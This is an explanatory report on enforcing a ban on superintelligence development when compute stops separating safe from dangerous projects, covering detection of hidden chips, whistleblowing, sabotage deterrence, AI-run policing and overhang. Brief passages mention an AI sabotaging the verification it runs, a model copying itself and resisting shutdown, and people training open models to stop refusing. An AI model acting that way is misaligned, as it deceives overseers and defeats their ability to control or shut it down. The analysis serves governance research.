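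Controls on uranium enrichment concentrate on equipment. Export guidelines circulated by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, cover equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix F to Part 110* has a similar list for laser enrichment plants. Much of the underlying physics stayed public. Laser Focus World's *Silex uranium-enrichment scheme may not be mature enough for practical use* (2007) reported that reviewers working for the IAEA judged in 2007 that SILEX, a laser enrichment process, wasn't mature enough to make weapons material. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) described an academic paper that estimated which lasers the process would need and how to arrange the units into a plant for weapons-grade uranium. Researchers in Russia,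 India and China were also working on the relevant lasers.

This openness hasn't yet led to a basement bomb factory, largely because the last step is hard. *Laser Isotope Separation Uranium Enrichment* says the technology may be too difficult even for technically advanced states. Governments can also control the uranium itself. An efficient learning algorithm might have no comparable last step, since anyone with a suitable computer could run it. AI regulators could leave basic research open and intervene only when somebody demonstrated a dramatic gain in training efficiency. They would then have plenty of time to act if Habryka is right, but perhaps none if Byrnes is.

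### American limits on banning publication

The US government can restrict experiments and funding much more easily than publication. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, which is called prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

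Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out without government files. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government used this law to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so the rule offers weak support for a similar law on AI.

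Restricting algorithms also raises the question of whether code counts as speech. The United States classed encryption software as a munition until 1996 and continued to require export licenses for much of it afterwards. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protected a mathematician's encryption code and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

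*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more encouraging for a regulator. The court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge might reason the same way about training code or a model's parameters, which a computer can use directly.

Other laws can restrict some research before it becomes public. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But the orders apply to patent applications, and a researcher can give an algorithm away without filing one. Export rules can require a license before an American shares controlled technology with a foreigner, but they were not designed to keep Americans from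 sharing it with one another. Papers that explain a learning algorithm in words and equations would be the hardest thing to suppress, and Byrnes expects the most dangerous ideas to spread through such papers.

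## Enforcement when compute no longer separates safe from dangerous projects

A compute limit stops working when a dangerous project needs no more hardware than many harmless ones. Governments can still lower the limit, but an inspector who finds the hardware learns almost nothing about what its owner is doing. If enough forbidden research continues, better algorithms will eventually make any compute limit ineffective, and governments will need other ways to find dangerous projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, very little work exists on what those could be.

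### Where detection fails

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the size at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". The paper divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, getting new chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden chips fails first, because small sites look like other buildings.

| Size of site | What an observer sees from outside | Similar places in the world |
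|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of businesses that use as much power |

A program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors making 1,000 visits a year could see most of the data centers in the top row every year, but would need 10 to 30 years to see those in the bottom row. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

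A government that tries hard to conceal a site can hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without drawing on the grid.

Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should work for longer, because governments do both chip by chip. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI chips, so the two measures stop helping once gaming cards are enough for a dangerous project.

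Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, so nobody can directly observe when a compute limit has become too high to prevent one. The clearest warning would come if a government team testing forbidden methods under guard matched the strongest pre-ban models on a cluster too small to require registration. Hardware evidence has also stopped being useful if nearly all the sites flagged for their purchases or power use turn out to be harmless, while informants reveal the real violations. A third sign is that enough chips are missing from the register for hundreds of dangerous projects. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million AI chips have no traceable owner today, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100.

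### Ten other levers

| Lever | What it detects or deters | Actors it reaches | Dependence on scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses, travel rules and prison | Deters people with careers to lose | Firms and known researchers | Low |
| Paid whistleblowing | Reveals secret projects | Firms, and less reliably states and small groups | Medium, since projects with less hardware need fewer people |
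| Checks on money and data | Detects hiring, chip rental and unusual datasets | Firms and well-funded groups | High, since a cheap project makes no unusual payments |
| Monitoring of cloud inference | Detects forbidden research done with rented AI | Firms, groups and individuals who rent | High, since people with enough hardware needn't rent |
| Limits on model release | Stops new models from spreading | Firms | Low, but no use against models already released |
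| Intelligence work | Reveals what particular suspects are doing | States, firms and groups already under suspicion | Medium, since chips are the main physical trace |
| Sanctions | Deters governments from running or sheltering projects | States | Medium, since cutting off chips hurts only countries that need them |
| Sabotage and force | Delays or deters known projects | Mainly states | High, since an attacker needs a target |
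| Stigma | Discourages recruits and investors | Anyone who shares it | Low |
| AI run by the authorities | Finds violations in more records than people could read | Anyone whose records the authorities hold | Low |

### Controls on people

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The people who continued would also be those least afraid of the law.

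Licensing works best on organizations with something to lose. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance, and that five or more employees from different departments regularly sign statements that their organization is doing no forbidden work. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts this way and can face criminal charges for lying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also raises the possibility of making AI staff report foreign trips, and of changing immigration law so that experts stay in countries that enforce a ban. These measures don't affect someone who learned the field from public papers and never applied for a license.

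Scher models paid whistleblowing on the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A secret AI project might have no money to confiscate, so governments would have to fund the rewards. Money may not be the main motive, however. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined had apparently acted for moral reasons, and that 57 to 67% suffered retaliation. The cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably favour people with admirable motives, but they suggest that protection matters at least as much as payment.

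Whistleblowers are hardest to protect inside a state project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors meet each relevant employee for the same length of time, so that the government can't tell who gave them information. To do this, inspectors must know that the project exists and who works there.

If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, someone would almost certainly report a 500-member project within the year, while a ten-member project would have about a 10% chance of being reported.

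Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on secret projects. Agencies could watch former AI researchers' communications and finances, or run stings in which an agent pretends to recruit for an illegal lab. Stings also deter people, because any job offer might be a trap. Finding a group that nobody suspects is much harder, although people who break the ban out of conviction may give themselves away by publishing results or organizing events. Scher warns that governments might use some of these powers for political repression.

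Stigma and fear of the technology can deter people even without surveillance. Carlsmith, who also wrote the report on the brain's computing power, gives an example with two rival countries. Each faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to hold back may then prefer to hold back too, even if nobody would punish it for racing. The example assumes that both countries believe these numbers. As hardware gets cheaper, more people can afford to build superintelligence, and one person who thinks the danger is imaginary is enough to break the ban.

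### Money, data, rented computing and new models

Banks can report chip rentals and sudden hiring, but this would expose a company more easily than a few people using their savings. Inspectors could also review the training data used on monitored clusters, for instance to enforce a limit on AI-generated text, but a group with its own machines could still train on whatever it has already downloaded.

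Cloud providers can run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on users' prompts and the models' answers. Many AI companies already do this to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything. Users might also disguise their work by splitting it into innocent-looking tasks.

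Scher points out that reviewing the training code on large clusters would also stop a secret group from inventing a method on its own machines and then renting a large cluster to use it. This review helps for as long as the group needs the large cluster.

For new models, Scher suggests keeping code to at most 5% of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. These limits could make permitted models less useful to violators. However, a model may score low only because the testers didn't get its best performance out of it.

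### Open-weight models already released

An open-weight model is a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A government can order websites to remove the file and make keeping a copy a crime, but it can't confirm that every copy is gone. The model runs without a connection to its developer, so nobody can switch it off remotely. Training it to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection, because people who have the parameters can train it to stop refusing.

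The enforcement problem becomes much more serious if a released model can do AI research. According to Scher, most secret projects now need both human experts and compute, but with such a model they would need only compute. Licenses, interviews and stings would then lose much of their value. The AI's research would also reduce the compute needed for the next model, so the remaining hardware controls would weaken faster.

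Governments should probably plan for a time when compute no longer separates safe from dangerous projects. The best AI systems had nearly reached the human score on PostTrainBench by August 2026, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. A ban that takes years to negotiate will probably begin after open-weight models with similar scores are public.

A shortage of chips would still slow a rogue group, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that progress could also become harder for such groups over time, especially if the most advanced methods had stayed secret for years. This would help a ban most if it started before companies published their best methods.

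### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. The threatened state would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centers as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would come before the project succeeds.

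The MIRI draft contains a similar threat. It would let members sabotage, seize or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, normally only after measures such as sanctions had failed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and the conditions under which it would stop attacking, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents.

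Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would work because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. This argument is sound for today's projects, but it depends on their size.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that states can tell when a rival crosses a forbidden line and that they have a credible way to respond. Neither condition holds for a project that fits in an office, because rival states don't know that it exists or where to attack it.

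MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay even a large project. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged, and a developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy. MIRI therefore proposes threatening action much earlier, when a country begins making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. Those activities are easier to see than progress in AI research, but that advantage disappears once a dangerous project requires neither.

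Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. They also intend MAIM to last only for some years, until states can verify each other's behavior more reliably. That is a reasonable aim for a temporary arrangement, but it doesn't help a ban that has to last after hardware stops being a useful test of whether a project is dangerous.

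Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. He is doubtful partly because training could move to hardened or scattered sites. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that states rarely launch preventive attacks, even with good reason. North Korea, for example, correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it getting nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects can resist covert sabotage, only missile strikes will be left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

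When a project is too small to attack, a state can still threaten the host country with sanctions, which gives that country's government a reason to search for illegal projects and not to shelter them. But sanctions can't ensure that the government finds a group it has never heard of, and other states may be unable to tell whether it is ignorant or lying.

### Using strong AI to police the ban

Scher suggests that AI systems review code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organizations and report only violations. This would be faster than human inspection and could better protect trade secrets. Intelligence agencies could also use AI to connect small clues, such as purchases, resignations and messages, that no analyst would have time to compare.

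However, the reviewing AI has to understand AI research very well to recognize a disguised new training method. A model that capable could do the forbidden research itself if someone stole it or an official misused it. Scher adds that users might trick the reviewing AI, or that it might sabotage the verification on its own initiative.

The trade-off gets worse over time. If the authorities obey their own ban, their AI stays about as capable as it was at the start, while secret projects keep improving. Officials would have a good argument for training something stronger, and rival governments would have good reason to suspect a race. Carlsmith warns that collective restraint on AI tends to concentrate power, and an AI that reads everyone's records and is stronger than any other would be an extreme case of that concentration.

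The safer choice is to keep using models from before the ban and give them more computing power for each investigation. Governments would have far more chips than any small group, so they could run many copies, let each one work for longer, and have people check the results. This wouldn't make up for a large difference in ability. If a secret project had a much more capable AI than the police had, the ban would already be close to failing.

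The authorities could also use AI defensively, for example by fixing vulnerable software before a dangerous AI could exploit it. Scher and colleagues doubt that defense alone would be enough, because attacks may come before the repairs are finished and some weapons may have no affordable defense.

### Ten people and one rack of servers

If ten people learned how to train a superintelligence with 10^23 FLOP, they could do it in a year on four ordinary servers, each with eight fast gaming cards running at half speed. The servers would fit in one rack, and the cards would cost about $80,000 at $2,500 each. Suppose the training would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and gaming cards improve by 8% a year. A project this small would then become possible after about 8 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, or 19 years if they improve 1.5×.

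The rack is below MIRI's starting cluster limits for both speed and memory. If governments had lowered the limits as fast as algorithms improved, the group would have to register its rack, but so would the owners of almost every PC. The cards draw about 16 kilowatts, too little for satellites or electricity records to reveal them. A rule that sellers report orders of more than ten cards would expose a single purchase of 32, but ten people could buy three or four each.

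The group would look like a small software company to banks. Cloud monitoring might catch it if its members asked a commercial model for help, but a good open-weight model would let them do everything on their own machines.

Controls on people have a better chance. If several members used to work for AI companies, an interviewer might notice that they had all left their jobs for the same obscure firm. A member might also inform on the group. If each has a 1% chance of doing so per year, the chance of a report over three years of preparation and training is about 26%, and higher if relatives or former friends know. Recruitment is probably the group's most dangerous moment, because anyone it approaches could be an undercover agent or could refuse and call the police. Stigma makes refusals more likely. A group of old friends who never recruit anyone avoids most of this risk.

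Once the police have an address and a warrant, they can easily stop the project by seizing the rack, although they also have to find any copies of the method and the partly trained model. If a government is protecting the group, other states can impose sanctions or bomb the building, but they need the address too. The group needs a year to finish on its slow hardware, so police and other states have that long to find it. After another year of 3× algorithmic progress, a similar group would need only four months.

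AI could search for the group by comparing records on everyone who owns similar equipment. Suppose there are a million such owners and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 innocent people, which a large police force could manage. But the system would need private data on all one million owners, and it might still miss the group because its designers would have few real cases to learn from.

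Even very good policing might not be enough if many groups tried to build superintelligence. If the authorities had a 90% chance of stopping each group, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the first seven succeeded.

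## What a late start or a late collapse would mean

An early start would give governments more time before they had to search for groups that small. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year without a ban and 1.5× a year under one. Each year of delay then allows as much algorithmic progress as 2.7 years under the ban. If training a superintelligence takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold for 17 years if it started now, but for less than 12 if it started in two years. Companies would also keep adding chips during the delay. That is partly why, in the AI Futures Project's model, a compute freeze in 2027 delays automated coding by nine years and a freeze in 2029 by only one.

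In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project writes that secret projects also become much more worrying if a deal starts after AI has automated coding. In the Plan A story, the deal is signed in 2029, a year before that point. The project's newer forecasts put automated coding before 2029, so a deal signed that year would probably come too late to avoid the added danger.

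### Developments that governments couldn't undo

In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone learns to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
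| Training limits | None | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI or longer inference get around the limits |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one starts running without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change | None |

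Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. A developer that had trained such a model couldn't prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and an ordinary training run leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, even extreme measures might fail. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers such measures, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet.

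Many of the developments make others worse. For example, distributed training is a bigger threat when more chips are missing. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips before it starts, and a long public negotiation would give them time.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably already make up almost half of China's AI compute. The remotely accessed chips are less of a problem for a ban, because they sit in data centers that the host countries can inspect.

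Governments may not notice when they lose the ability to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether an AI could drive dangerous research by itself. Barnett therefore advises acting early. This argument alone could justify almost any restriction at any time, so his case depends heavily on his claim that the steps he recommends impose little burden.

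He recommends five measures. Governments should find existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it. They should also use export controls to keep chip production concentrated, and pay for monitoring technology that can distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by states. AI companies should have to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. Finally, the United States and China should start exchanging information, such as the locations of their large data centers.

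These steps would cost little compared with a ban, and most would be useful even if no ban followed. But none of them directly slows algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Even if governments took all five steps, a training limit imposed a few years from now might hold for only half as long as one imposed today.

### What builds up during a ban

If a ban collapses after ten years in which algorithms improved 1.5× a year, the same hardware can do about 58 times as much work (1.5^10 ≈ 58). Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains why this sudden jump, called an overhang, is dangerous. When AI improves gradually, developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. But after a pause, everyone may rush to use the accumulated progress at once, and the next AI could be far more powerful than any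 people have dealt with.

An overhang can consist of hardware, better algorithms, or both. Hardware includes stored chips, which developers could use immediately, and factories that could quickly make more. The table shows the overhang that different policies would leave after ten years.

| Policy during the ban | Gain from algorithms | Hardware when the ban collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training only | 59,000× at 3× a year | All existing chips, and factories making much cheaper ones |
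| Slow research, keep the chips | 58× at 1.5× a year | All existing chips |
| Slow research, destroy chips and factories | 58× | Very little for years |
| Almost stop research, keep the chips | 2.6× at 1.1× a year | All existing chips |

Destroying chips doesn't remove the algorithmic overhang. If governments destroyed 98% of the world's AI chips, ten years of algorithmic progress at 1.5× a year would make the remaining 2% about 58× as productive, enough to do slightly more work than the whole stock did at the start. Stopping research instead would leave the chips intact, and a government that left the treaty could switch its chips back on within weeks. The 58× figure also assumes that methods developed in small experiments work equally well in large training runs. Some would fail and others would do better than expected, so nobody could predict the results of the first large runs after a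 collapse very well.

Plan A tries to keep the overhang in hardware. The AI Futures Project wants AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, because the two governments can destroy each other's chips if the deal breaks down but can't make anyone forget an algorithm. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder" that companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research. He is right if the governments hesitate to destroy the chips, which seems quite likely in a crisis when each also wants them for itself.

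Another problem, raised by a reader of the Plan A announcement, is that companies that are behind catch up with the leaders during a pause, so a collapse could start a race among dozens of labs instead of two or three. This applies mainly to Plan A, which lets companies train models up to a shared ceiling. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may train a model to catch up, though existing open-weight models would give newcomers a start.

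Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a long halt, lets chip factories keep growing slowly. Another commenter called this a mistake because decades of improvements in chips would make AI progress much faster once the halt ended, possibly leaving the world worse off than with no halt. The commenter would instead shrink the stock of chips and ban research on more efficient ones, which seems right for any halt that might fail.

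Algorithmic overhang is harder to avoid, because some of it comes from the research that a ban is supposed to make time for. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) without also improving algorithms.

### Secret projects when chips are scarce

Destroying the chip industry would make hidden chips more valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example in a reply under the announcement. Suppose that by 2040 people have learned to live without advanced computing and talks on restarting AI have stalled. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. It would probably have superintelligence within a few years of that, and nobody else would have anything comparable.

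His example isn't extreme. A gain of ten to a hundred times in ten years is 1.26× to 1.6× a year, about what MIRI expects under a treaty. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than six times as large as his hypothetical stock. At 1.5× a year, 100,000 chips would do the work of 5.8 million after ten years if they all survived. If they failed at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, about 13,500 would be left, but they would do the work of 780,000, so the project would still be almost eight times as powerful as when it began. But if nearly all chips wear out at around five years old, the project would have almost none left, unless it had stored some unused.

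The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry gave several reasons to fear secret projects less:

- Rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, which leaves time to revive the deal.
- Spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering a secret project, and governments that had just blown up their own chipmaking machines would very likely bomb it.
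- A secretly built AI would find no large data centers or robot factories to take over. It would have to build its own, and other countries would see them.

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine suggests how long rebuilding might take. The effort began around 2019. According to a Reuters report cited in the same discussion, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to make working chips by 2028. If it meets that target, one machine will have taken about nine years, even with experienced staff and state support. A country that had built such machines before might be faster, but it couldn't easily hide a whole industry.

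The detection estimate is less reassuring. It is one person's guess, and even if it is correct that each project has a 70% chance of being discovered, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three independent projects would go undetected. Another commenter argued that the United States and China would each be tempted to cheat no matter how dangerous they thought AI was. The proposer answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them.

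The AI Futures Project estimated how large a secret project could be if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and both China and the United States acted competently. In its estimate, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median, before allowing for later detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the number in Kokotajlo's example.

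One branch of the Plan A story follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that would take about one year in an open race. Plan A's reply was that the world in this story has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about 1/200 as much research compute. Tadepalli's simple model implies that such a project would work about eleven times more slowly with the same amount of labor. A ten-year delay is therefore plausible, although leaked algorithms would shorten it.

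A different reader doubted that so much hardware could be safe. If a human brain does about 10^15 operations per second, 1.5 million H100s could run at least a million simulated brains, or fewer at higher speed. One running 100 times faster than a person would get 25 years of experience in three months. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering a forbidden algorithm. More legal chips would help other countries stay ahead of such a project, but they wouldn't stop it from building a superintelligence, and under a long ban those countries wouldn't be advancing.

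The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. For a long ban, dismantling seems better if the main danger is governments openly abandoning the treaty, and worse if it is one of them cheating successfully. A reserve of monitored chips would reduce a cheater's advantage, but its owner could also use it to break out of the treaty.

### A permanent ban and a temporary one

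If a ban has the same chance p of failing each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows the real failure rate. Scott Alexander's two examples of arms control in Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties and the Iran deal, give two failures in about 32 years, or 6% a year. But two examples are far too few to establish a rate, and he picked agreements that had ended.

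A temporary ban can succeed even if it eventually collapses, as long as it lasts until the necessary safety research is done. A ban with a 2% yearly risk of collapse has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. If the research that Scher and colleagues want to make time for takes ten years, a collapse in year twelve would matter much less, provided developers used what researchers had learned. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, though he warns that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't had time to adapt.

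How much a temporary ban achieves depends on how people use the time. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A partly because very capable AIs could do safety research during the delay. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry is more optimistic about simply waiting, and hopes that in a hundred years the great powers might get along as well as France and Germany do now.

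A permanent ban with any constant yearly risk of failure, however small, will eventually fail. It also means giving up whatever protection AI might offer against other dangers, a loss that grows the longer the ban lasts. In 2023 Alexander guessed that there was about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a greater than 50% chance that, without AI, the next century would bring human extinction or severe social decline.

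The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant. If it began at 2% and grew by a twentieth each year as dangerous training got cheaper, the ban would have a 78% chance of lasting 10 years but only about a 1% chance of lasting 50. If it began at 2% and halved every ten years, the ban would have a 74% chance of never failing. The commenter who criticized Plan S gave reasons why the risk might fall: hidden chips would wear out, owners would sell them to buy-back programs, staff would leak, and hiding chips would become more shameful. All of these reduce the number of hidden chips, so they lower the risk only if the chips disappear at least as fast as algorithms improve.
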